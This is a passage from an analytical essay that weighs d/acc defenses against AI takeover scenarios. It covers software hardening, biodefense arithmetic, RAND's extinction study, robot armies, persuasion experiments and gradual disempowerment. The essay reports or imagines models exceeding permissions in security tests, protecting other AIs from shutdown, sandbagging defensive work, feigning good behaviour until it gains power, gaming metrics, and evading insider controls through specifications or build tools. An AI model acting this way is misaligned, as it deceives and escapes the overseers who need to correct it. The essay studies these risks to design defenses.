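Project Glasswing is in tension with d/acc because one company chooses who counts as a defender. A small hospital or an unpaid programmer may not be included. But releasing the same tool to everyone at once would let attackers find bugs before anyone had time to fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developing AI for defense can also speed up offense. A temporary head start for defenders, followed by wide release, would be a reasonable compromise against human attackers. If the new model is misaligned, though, the program gives it an early and detailed look at the code of the organizations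 that most need protection.

### An attacker that already works inside

The defenses described so far mostly keep outsiders from getting in. A misaligned AI may already be running in its developer's data center, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. It may also write much of the developer's code and hold valid credentials for the developer's systems. An AI in that position could do a great deal of harm without exploiting any software vulnerabilities.

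Some current models exceed their permissions. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with something that other people's software relies on.) But OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. Neither shows that the model has long-term goals of its own.

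Organizations already have ways to limit what dishonest employees can do. A bank may require one person to prepare a large payment and another to approve it. It may also give each employee access only to the accounts they need. Companies can treat AI agents the same way, with narrow permissions, credentials that expire quickly and records that the agent can't alter. Verified software helps because it can enforce these limits. In the helicopter test, the hackers began inside the system, and its verified partitions still contained them.

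These methods weaken as companies give AI more work. The second signature adds little if it comes from a copy of the same model, and current models sometimes protect other AIs from shutdown. A human approver can check one payment but not thousands of code changes a day. Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to widen them. The few agents that maintain the permission system would need especially close supervision, because they could give the other agents access.

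Formal verification also helps less if the suspect AI controls more than the proof. If it writes the specification, it can leave out the requirement that matters. If it controls the tools that turn source code into a running program, the program may differ from the one that people verified. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that such tools could add a hidden flaw to a program whose source code looked clean. Several organizations can guard against this by building the program separately and comparing the results, provided they don't all use the suspect AI's tools.

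People could therefore get some protection from an AI insider by writing the critical specifications themselves, using a small proof checker that predates the AI, and controlling the keys and build machines without its help. They would have to do this before they depended on the AI, since a misaligned AI might do the defensive work badly to avoid being limited. Even perfect enforcement would allow whatever people had authorized, so if a government gave an AI command of its drones, secure software would carry out the AI's orders.

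### Tests that would tell the sides apart

Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will separate attacks that start outside the network from those that start with a foothold inside it. After testing Mythos Preview, the institute had also said it wanted to simulate hardened networks, with defensive software and people responding in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Both changes would fill gaps in the December result.

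A more direct test of Buterin's claim would compare two versions of the same network, one built to ordinary good practice and one with a formally verified core and software that the best available AI had already searched for bugs. The strongest models, with their safeguards off, would attack both networks while a security team with its own AI defended them. Researchers would repeat the exercise with each new generation of models on both sides. If attackers succeeded less and less often against the verified network, that would support Buterin's claim. If they kept succeeding through ordinary bugs in unverified code, that would suggest developers should verify more of it, while repeated failures in the specifications, the chips or the people would suggest that more proofs about code would not help much.

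To test the insider problem, researchers should also let the attacking model start with a valid account or write part of the network's software before the exercise begins. A network that resists outsiders could fail this test. Even years of good results would cover only the models that took part, and a superintelligence could find a vulnerability they had all missed. But governments could use the results to decide which systems to trust with an AI's signing keys and which to keep under human control or off the network.

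## Can people be protected from engineered disease and physical force?

Secure computers would not stop a disease from spreading or an army from occupying a city. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons and hunts the survivors with drones. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that equipment in buildings, fast tests and stronger immune systems could keep the biological attack from working as planned. He says much less about armies, and Kokotajlo thinks an army could still defeat people who survived the disease.

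### The arithmetic of contagion

A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 2, then 100 cases lead to 200 more, and those lead to 400. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Measles has an R of about 12 to 18 among people without immunity, which makes it one of the most contagious diseases known.

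Buterin gives rough guesses for three kinds of defense. Filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or kill viruses in the air, and he thinks they could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay away from others, might cut it threefold. A general boost to the immune defenses of the airways would make people harder to infect and cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together:

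4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

With an eighteenfold cut in transmission, each person with measles would infect 0.7 to 1 others on average, so the disease would die out or at worst hold steady. Buterin concludes that no existing airborne disease could keep spreading. But he estimates the total reduction at perhaps 10–20 times, and with a tenfold cut each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, so measles would keep spreading. He adds that these figures are far from the theoretical limits. An engineered disease might also be worse than measles. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) expect such diseases to be very contagious, spread before symptoms appear and evade vaccines.

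Getting R below 1 would be valuable even if it didn't prevent every infection. Each person the attacker infects directly would then lead to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including their own, or about 3.3 cases at an R of 0.7. To infect everyone at that R, an attacker would have to infect almost a third of the world's population directly, whereas at an R of 2 a few cases could start a pandemic.

### When the factors don't multiply

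The three factors multiply only if each defense works just as well on the transmission that the others fail to stop, which may not be true. A person who tests positive and stays home spends days close to their family, and a ceiling filter does little against a cough from half a meter away. The same people may also skip the test, refuse the immune treatment and work in badly ventilated buildings.

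The threefold reduction from testing is also hard to achieve, because people would have to prevent two thirds of the infections they would otherwise cause. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, about 60% of people stay home when they test positive. Even if their tests worked instantly and they infected nobody afterward, transmission would fall by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. The combined reduction would then be 15-fold instead of 18-fold, and the most contagious measles would have an R of 1.2.

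Coverage matters still more. Suppose the full eighteenfold cut applies to most of the contacts through which a disease spreads, and the defenses do nothing about the remaining share, u:

new R = old R × (u + (1 − u)/18)

The last column of the table uses an R of 3, which is roughly that of the original strain of Covid-19.

| Share of transmission covered | Total reduction | Measles | A disease with an R of 3 |
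|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.7–1.0 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 9.7-fold | 1.2–1.9 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 6.7-fold | 1.8–2.7 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 3-fold | 4.1–6.1 | 1.0 |

Leaving 5% of transmission uncovered nearly halves the protection, which is enough to let measles spread. Covering 70% of transmission would almost be enough to stop something like the first Covid-19 strain. Partial deployment could therefore prevent many natural pandemics but still fail against a disease that an AI had designed to be extremely contagious.

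In the Covid-19 model from *A computational framework for modelling infectious disease policy* (2022), cutting spread between households worked much better than cutting it within them. Precautions at home could not control the epidemic unless people also made very deep cuts in spread between households. That is a reason to equip schools, workplaces and buses before homes.

### Results from buildings with people in them

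Engineers compare ways of cleaning air by their equivalent air changes per hour, the amount of fresh air that would reduce the virus by the same amount. If the air is well mixed, exposure is inversely proportional to the total, so a room with two changes an hour would need eight for Buterin's fourfold cut.

Some equipment can exceed that. Far-UVC lamps emit a short wavelength of ultraviolet light that kills viruses but appears to do little harm to skin and eyes, so they can be used in occupied rooms. According to *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, a new $500 lamp provides about 11.6 equivalent air changes an hour in a room of 30 square meters. Adding one to a room that already had two air changes an hour would reduce exposure almost sevenfold. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* reports a large reduction in infectious virus in the air of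 an occupied room. Lerner and colleagues also cite a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, where raising ventilation to 14–15 air changes an hour reduced infections among close contacts by 97%.

Trials that count infections have mostly been less encouraging. British researchers compared 48 nursing homes that received air purifiers with 47 that did not, and found no reduction in winter respiratory infections. But CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that a home counted as following the instructions if it ran the purifiers at least 20% of the time, and that staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise. Two outside experts calculated that the purifiers provided only one or two air changes an hour. If a room already gets two air changes an hour, a purifier that adds two more cuts exposure by half while it is on, but by only 10%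 on average if it runs a fifth of the time.

Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested ultraviolet devices that ran continuously in four Australian care homes. Infections were 9% lower in the treated areas, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A second analysis, which followed the trend over 110 weeks, found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so they would very likely have detected a fourfold one. However, they put the devices in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, but not in residents' own rooms.

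The most striking result, from Danish care homes, is hard to trust. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ordinary care homes with one that had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms and another that also had them in residents' rooms. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. They were 31% lower in the home with more lamps, with uncertainty ranging from a large reduction to a doubling. The study did not assign homes at random, and the home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, which few of the others did. Kristensen and colleagues suspect bias or chance, and at least one of them is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps.

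Fast testing has also had mixed results. In 20 Toronto nursing homes during the 2024–25 season, some staff could run laboratory-quality virus tests on site instead of waiting days for results. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* reports that these homes tested twice as often and started flu treatment sooner. They sent about four fewer residents per 100 beds to emergency departments, but their outbreaks were no fewer or smaller. More testing found more cases, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Staff mainly tested people who already had symptoms, whereas Buterin wants devices that detect infections without anyone deciding to test.

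These trials are good evidence that a few devices in a few rooms will not cut transmission fourfold. They don't test a town where every shared room has strong air cleaning that nobody can switch off, which is much closer to what Buterin proposes.

### Few buildings have the equipment

Deployment is still at an early stage. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (October 2026) announces that a Canadian coalition has letters of intent for its first hospital-wide pilots of one ultraviolet device. Schools are not much further along. Only five of the 62 publications reviewed in *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* were intervention studies. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds HEPA Purifiers Alone May Not Be Enough* reports that, in a study of 200 American classrooms, exposure to airborne viruses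 was still high in rooms with purifiers.

At $500 each, lamps for 100 million rooms would cost $50 billion before installation and maintenance. That is far less than Covid-19 cost the world, so money is probably not the main obstacle. *Exploring far-UVC* points to incentives instead. No single regulator approves the lamps, so no company wants to pay for the expensive trials that cautious hospitals and schools expect. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, has begun paying for some of that research. First results were expected in mid-2026, according to UNMC's December announcement, *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025).

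Buterin might reply that AI would speed all this up, and that the second-best AI could fit out the buildings. AI could certainly design and make better lamps. But the British trial went wrong because of noise, residents with dementia and tired staff. A defense against a surprise attack also has to run every day for years before anyone needs it. Lerner and colleagues therefore want equipment that is cheap to run, safe over decades and robust to human error. Cleaning the air in advance has the advantage of working on diseases nobody has detected yet.

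### Raising the alarm

The usual virus tests look for known genetic sequences. Buterin also wants machines that read whatever genetic material is in the environment, so they could detect a new virus spreading unnoticed.

Suppose infections double every four days. If the alarm sounds when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease, it will reach everyone after about ten more doublings, or 40 days. An alarm at one in 100,000 leaves 66 days. If cleaner air also lengthened the doubling time to eight days, the earlier alarm would leave 133 days. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so these figures slightly understate the time available, but they show how much each defense increases the benefit of the other.

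Someone would still have to act on the alarm. The diseases in *AI 2027* don't make anyone ill until the chemical spray triggers them, so officials would see an unfamiliar sequence in many healthy people and have to decide whether to close schools. They would probably ask an AI for advice, and if it was the one that released the disease, it could tell them not to worry.

### Attacks that don't rely on contagion

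Reducing transmission does nothing against a poison, because poison doesn't spread from person to person. Filters can catch a toxic powder but let many gases through, and ultraviolet light makes neither safe. In a comment on Kokotajlo's repost, Viliam imagined an AI that poisons drinking water while releasing a virus, and sends drones after the few people who had prepared. Biological defenses would still make an attack harder, because poisoning each city separately takes far more people or machines than starting an epidemic. Success would then depend mostly on physical reach, which an AI with millions of robots would have.

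Buterin's biological arguments don't cover mirror life either. Nobody has made a mirror-image organism. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade much of the immune system of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could keep them in check. They recommended that nobody create them.

People might catch mirror bacteria from soil or food instead of from one another, so R would be a poor guide to the danger. Filters would still remove the bacteria from indoor air, but they would not protect crops and forests. Buterin is probably right that mirror life could not defeat humanity suddenly, but a slow disaster could be just as permanent if nobody knew how to reverse it. The scientists' advice also amounts to preventing the threat at its source, and stopping a secret laboratory means going after the people responsible, an approach Buterin wants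 less of.

Buterin's biological arguments also don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones. Machines that small carry too little energy to fly far, and walls, fine screens and other drones could stop many of them. But the attacker can choose where to send its drones, so defenders have to protect every place where people live. The result would depend heavily on which side could build more machines.

### RAND's study of extinction

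Vermeer, who wrote the RAND paper on emergency measures against a rogue AI, also led a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it using scenarios that involved nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and that they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

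The team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It considered disease a plausible extinction threat, though a hard one to carry out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also thought an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale.

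They concluded that the AI would need all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) fairly summarizes RAND's report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The report supports Buterin's view that killing everyone is hard, but it is much less reassuring about the scenario in *AI 2027*. By 2030 in that scenario, governments have given Consensus-1 weapons and factories, the public trusts it, and its robots can do the work of the people it kills. It has everything on RAND's list except perhaps the specific aim of wiping out humanity, and its goal of getting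 people out of the way is nearly equivalent.

The study also examines three known dangers separately, so it can't rule out a combination of them or a method that nobody has invented. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critique on LessWrong, reasonably complained that it lacked a concrete example. But critics have a good reason to be vague, since a convincing example might also be a usable plan.

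RAND's last requirement, that an AI be able to keep running without people, may be the best protection people have at present. If an AI killed everyone today, power stations would soon fail and nobody would replace its broken chips. An AI that wanted to survive would have to wait until robots could run the mines, power plants and chip factories. This protection weakens as people automate more jobs, and better air filters won't preserve it.

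### An army that builds itself

Kokotajlo grants that Buterin's defenses might prevent a sudden total victory. Even then, in his example, France would face American and Chinese robot armies during what he calls an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories, the factories build more robots, and output grows much faster than it could with human workers.

In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Even if output then stopped growing, they would make 18 million more by mid-2030, and if it doubled every six months, about 60 million. France has roughly 200,000 active military personnel. If a tenth of the 18 million robots fought, they would outnumber them nine to one.

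A simple model of combat shows how much that matters. In the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what happens when every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other. Larger forces lose fewer units and have more left to shoot with, so numbers count twice:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

If the robots outnumbered French units nine to one, each French unit would have to be 81 times as effective as a robot for an even fight. France would build robots too, but if the AI doubled its army every six months while France doubled its own every year, the AI's numerical lead would double each year and the effectiveness each French unit needed would quadruple.

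The weaker side tends to do better in real wars than this suggests. Lanchester's square law applies badly to fighters who hide in cities or mountains, where an attacker can't use all its forces at once. France could also threaten the factories with nuclear weapons, though an AI might scatter the factories and could keep copies of itself elsewhere. And robots require metal, electricity and chips, and supplies of these take time to expand. These obstacles could delay defeat for a long time, but they would not obviously prevent it, because the side with the faster-growing industry gains from delay.

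Local control of security, one of Buterin's preconditions, looks weak here for the reason Finnveden gave when he doubted that police forces could match a national military. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies. If they bought different systems, one hacked supplier might not disable them all, which would help against sabotage or a drone attack on one town. But against an army they would have to fight together, and their shared command would be an obvious target.

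### Surviving is different from staying in control

If the risk of partial failure doesn't deter an AI from attacking, the survivors might recover and fight back if they still have their governments, factories and an AI they can trust. Without these, they would be under the power of whoever owns the machines. For example, Viliam argued that a well-equipped group in a bunker would need an economy stronger than the AI's to win, and could hardly build one without being noticed.

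An AI might not try to kill anyone. Occupying armies have usually left most of the population alive, and an AI with overwhelming force could take the land and electricity it wanted. Filters and vaccines wouldn't prevent that. They matter most before an AI has an army, when a disease might be its only quick way to win.

Larger trials could settle much of the biological dispute. Researchers could equip the schools, offices, shops and buses of some towns before others, choose the order at random, and use sensors to check that the equipment was running. A 75% fall in infections would match Buterin's fourfold figure, while another result of 10% would mean that his total was far too high. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial that fixes one problem with the earlier trials. Its 848 devices in 12 nursing homes all appear to work, but hidden filters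 block the light in some, so neither staff nor residents know which ones work. The last treatment period ended in April 2026.

Governments can measure what the outcome of a robot war would depend on, even though nobody can run a trial of one. They could estimate how long power stations and chip factories would keep running without human workers, and how many of the world's robots take orders or updates from a single AI. They could also check whether any country besides the United States and China can make robots without parts from either. An AI would take a serious risk by attacking if the factories could run for only a few weeks and several countries could build their own robots. Once the factories can run for years and nearly all the robots answer to one AI, people who survived its first strike would have little chance of regaining control.

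## Can people be protected from AI persuasion and misplaced trust?

All the defenses described so far depend on people choosing to use them. A government has to pay for the air filters, and officials have to refuse to put every robot under one AI's command. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin considers an AI that convinces enough people that they don't need to defend themselves against it and that anyone who tries is a criminal. Good filters and secure code would then make little difference, because hardly anyone would install them.

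An AI might talk people into this mistake, and researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of volunteers. The AI might also win people's trust by giving good advice for years, which is much harder to study or prevent.

### Buterin's two answers

Buterin thinks people would resist a superhuman persuader better if they got their information from many places. He sees the internet already breaking up into smaller communities as Twitter loses its central role, and he welcomes this despite the chaos. The breakup would make it harder for an AI to reach everyone through one platform. But separate communities give little protection if their members all ask the same few AI models for advice, and an AI adviser can talk to an official privately without going through any platform.

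Buterin's other answer is a loyal personal AI that analyzes attempts to persuade its user and is only slightly weaker than the AI making them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He expects people to pay for such tools because they already want protection from scams.

He admits that getting everyone to use one within a few years would be very hard, so he would settle for equipping the officials and programmers who make the key decisions. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

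Kokotajlo objected that nobody in his scenario could supply such an analyzer. The only AI close to OpenBrain's in capability is DeepCent's, which American leaders would rightly distrust. His objection is convincing if the analyzer must be nearly as strong as the persuader. But officials might still have an older, weaker AI that they had good reason to trust, so it matters how much weaker than the persuader an adviser can be and still help.

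### How well AI persuades people now

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

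Training for persuasion also helped. At each turn, the researchers had a model write at least a dozen replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, even a thousandfold increase would add only about 5. Giving the model information about the individual added less than half a point. These results are some evidence against the idea that more intelligent AI will soon be irresistibly persuasive, though a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has tried.

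AI already persuades better than expert humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Many of the debaters then practiced against the AI that had beaten them, but their results did not improve significantly. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

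The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Officials could therefore weaken an AI persuader somewhat by accepting only short written advice and taking time over it, but it would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

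The effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an official might talk to an AI adviser every day, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

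### Why fact-checking would not be enough

The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by a newer version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. People rarely noticed such errors. In 2026, people were about as likely to think a persuader had lied whether few or many of its claims were false.

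A personal AI could catch many of these false claims, but the persuader might still be almost as effective. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. A misaligned AI could rely on facts and leave out those that count against its plan.

Looking for manipulative tactics has a similar weakness. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when the researchers told it to, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet telling it to use these tactics made it no better at changing people's minds about policy. The tactics did seem to help in some tests about health and money. An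 analyzer that counted them would still miss many effective arguments. Results from one country also might not apply in another, since participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

### Labels, warnings and a second AI

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot promoting a policy. Some participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide its goal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) instead tested a warning that an AI can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively, in two studies with 3,208 American participants.

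Other researchers have tried helping people during the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built a browser tool that alerts users when it detects manipulation, and tested it on 150 people planning a trip and researching a presentation (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to Buterin's idea. Its 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest while talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. In half of the conditions, a second, weaker AI read the conversation and privately advised the participant.

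| Protection | Tested by | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label identifying the chatbot as AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinions moved 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinions moved 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Warning about AI persuasion | Orchinik and Rand | Opinions moved about 8 points | About half as much |
| Alerts during the conversation | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | People followed 71.7% of steered recommendations | 53.7% |
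| Private advice from a second AI | Wachowiak and colleagues | The manipulator succeeded 65.4% of the time | 30.4% |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's instructions worked much better, but that requires someone to know the AI's real aims and report them honestly, and the developers of a misaligned AI would not know them. A general warning doesn't require this knowledge, and it did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. But it may not protect people from an AI that flatters them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed warnings changed how people saw such an AI but did not reliably make them less likely to accept its advice.

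The browser alerts helped even though 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message. People can apparently resist some manipulation without recognizing it. Three other versions of the tool, which explained the tactics beforehand or made users write a response, did not clearly help.

The second AI's results are the best evidence for Buterin's view. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models replaced the human participants. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without an adviser, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak adviser therefore provided almost nine tenths of the strong one's protection.

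But these were fairly easy cases for an adviser. The participants generally had the information to recognize a bad choice, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' fees. The manipulators were ordinary models following instructions, without special training to get past an adviser. A superintelligence might base its case on science that neither the official nor the adviser understood.

The adviser also made people more suspicious of honest AIs, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 35 points for manipulators. If rejecting good advice did as much harm as following bad advice, the adviser would be worth having only if at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. If following bad advice were a hundred times worse, about one manipulative conversation in 400 would be enough to justify it. This makes an adviser much more valuable for someone who controls weapons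 than for someone choosing a restaurant. But officials may turn it off if it keeps objecting to good advice.

When people can't judge a subject themselves, an opponent as strong as the persuader may help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of unfamiliar scientific questions. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI expert didn't improve it. Weaker AI judges mostly didn't improve after the debates. These results are encouraging for human oversight but less so for Buterin's analyzer. However, with two possible answers, 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing, and the method needs an opponent of equal strength, which Kokotajlo doubts anyone would have.

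### When the adviser has earned its trust

None of these protections works well against an AI that is useful and behaves well for years, because they would detect nothing wrong with its advice. Kokotajlo points out that OpenBrain's leaders decide in late 2027 that their AIs are aligned, and that everything they see afterward seems to confirm it.

Probability theory shows why a good record can mislead them. The odds that an AI is aligned change with its record as follows:

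new odds = old odds × (chance an aligned AI would have this record ÷ chance a misaligned AI would)

A misaligned AI that is waiting for power has strong reason to give good advice in the meantime. If it would produce the same record as an aligned AI, then that record, however long, doesn't change the odds that the AI is aligned. A good record is still strong evidence of competence, since an AI that gave good advice only 95% of the time would have a 0.6% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake. The danger is that leaders will treat this evidence of skill as evidence that the AI shares their goals.

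In a small-scale study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five science, logic and probability questions with an AI that was always right, sometimes right or always wrong on the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong AI still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better. Officials often get little feedback, because it can take years to learn whether advice about a treaty or a weapons program was good.

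Feedback does not help against an AI that has been right every time. For 24 participants in the first experiment, the AI gave four correct answers and then argued for a wrong one. Their confidence moved toward the wrong answer by 46 points on average, about the same as for everyone whose AI had been right. The researchers had chosen a question each participant was unsure about, so these people were easy to persuade. But leaders also rely on advisers most when they are unsure. In another experiment, a good record increased trust in AI advisers more than in human ones.

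A personal AI might be more useful if officials asked it how a recommendation would shift power, as well as whether the claims behind it were true. It could tell them what the recommendation would let the leading AI control, whether people could reverse the decision, and what would happen if the leading AI turned out to be misaligned. Even a fairly weak adviser could notice that a plan would put most of a country's drones under one system's control. Officials would still have to reject some good advice from an AI that had never failed them, and economic pressure to hand over authority would make that harder.

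### Testing a weaker adviser against a stronger persuader

A decisive experiment would need to last months and include both persuasion and earned trust. Participants, ideally people who make similar decisions at work, would repeatedly get advice from a strong AI. It would give most participants good advice many times and then recommend something harmful without stating anything false. With the others, it would stay honest throughout, so that researchers could measure the harm from wrongly distrusting it.

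Researchers would randomly assign participants to have no second adviser, an adviser as capable as the persuader, or an adviser one, two or three generations older than the persuader. Another group would get generic warnings as often as the adviser gives warnings, to show whether the adviser's reasoning helps or people simply become more cautious. The persuader should be told about the adviser and trained against it. Some decisions should depend on knowledge that neither the participant nor the adviser has.

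The most important result would be how quickly protection declines as the gap in ability grows. If an adviser three generations behind still prevented most of the harmful decisions without making people reject much more good advice, officials could get useful protection from an older AI they trusted. If protection disappeared after one generation, Buterin's plan would need a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the leading one. The researchers should repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, because a gap that is safe between today's systems may not be safe between more capable ones.

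## How people could lose control without any attack

People could lose control of their governments and economies without being attacked or misled. They might hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take the work back. Hardening protects people from attackers, and the defenses against persuasion protect them from an AI that is trying to mislead them, so neither is designed for this kind of loss. Buterin's list of takeover routes in *d/acc* doesn't include it.

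### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and several colleagues named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A version of the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that steady progress in AI could be enough to cause it, even if AI never improves suddenly and no AIs plot together. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

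1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't do without them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that ruins its members tends to die out.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including those of official, artist and companion.
3. Organizations that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant managers and ministers automate.
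4. Institutions then have less reason to look after people. Strikes, tax revolts and refusals to obey orders lose their force.
5. Losses in one area make the others harder to protect. Voters might ask the state to save jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and become richer if they succeed.

The paper cites rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, as a partial precedent. Many give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Norway's example is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, but Norway still needs people to run its oil industry, schools and army.

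In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that even very smart readers who accept that people could lose their economic importance avoid thinking about what this would do to states and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself may be partly to blame, since one commenter on its LessWrong page wanted more concrete scenarios. Two earlier essays provide some.

### Getting what people can measure

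The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure, in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Christiano doubts that AI catastrophe will look like a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. In Sam Clarke's summary, people put AI in charge of more and more law enforcement, business and logistics. At first the world looks great, and most people are much richer. But developers have trained the systems on stand-ins for what people want, such as positive feedback from their operators.

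Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 60% of them, and a police AI has to reduce the 600 reports. Preventing a tenth of the burglaries would cut reports to 540, but making reporting so tedious that only 45% of victims finish would cut them to 450 without preventing any burglaries. The second policy scores better, and an AI could arrive at it by trial and error without intending to deceive anyone.

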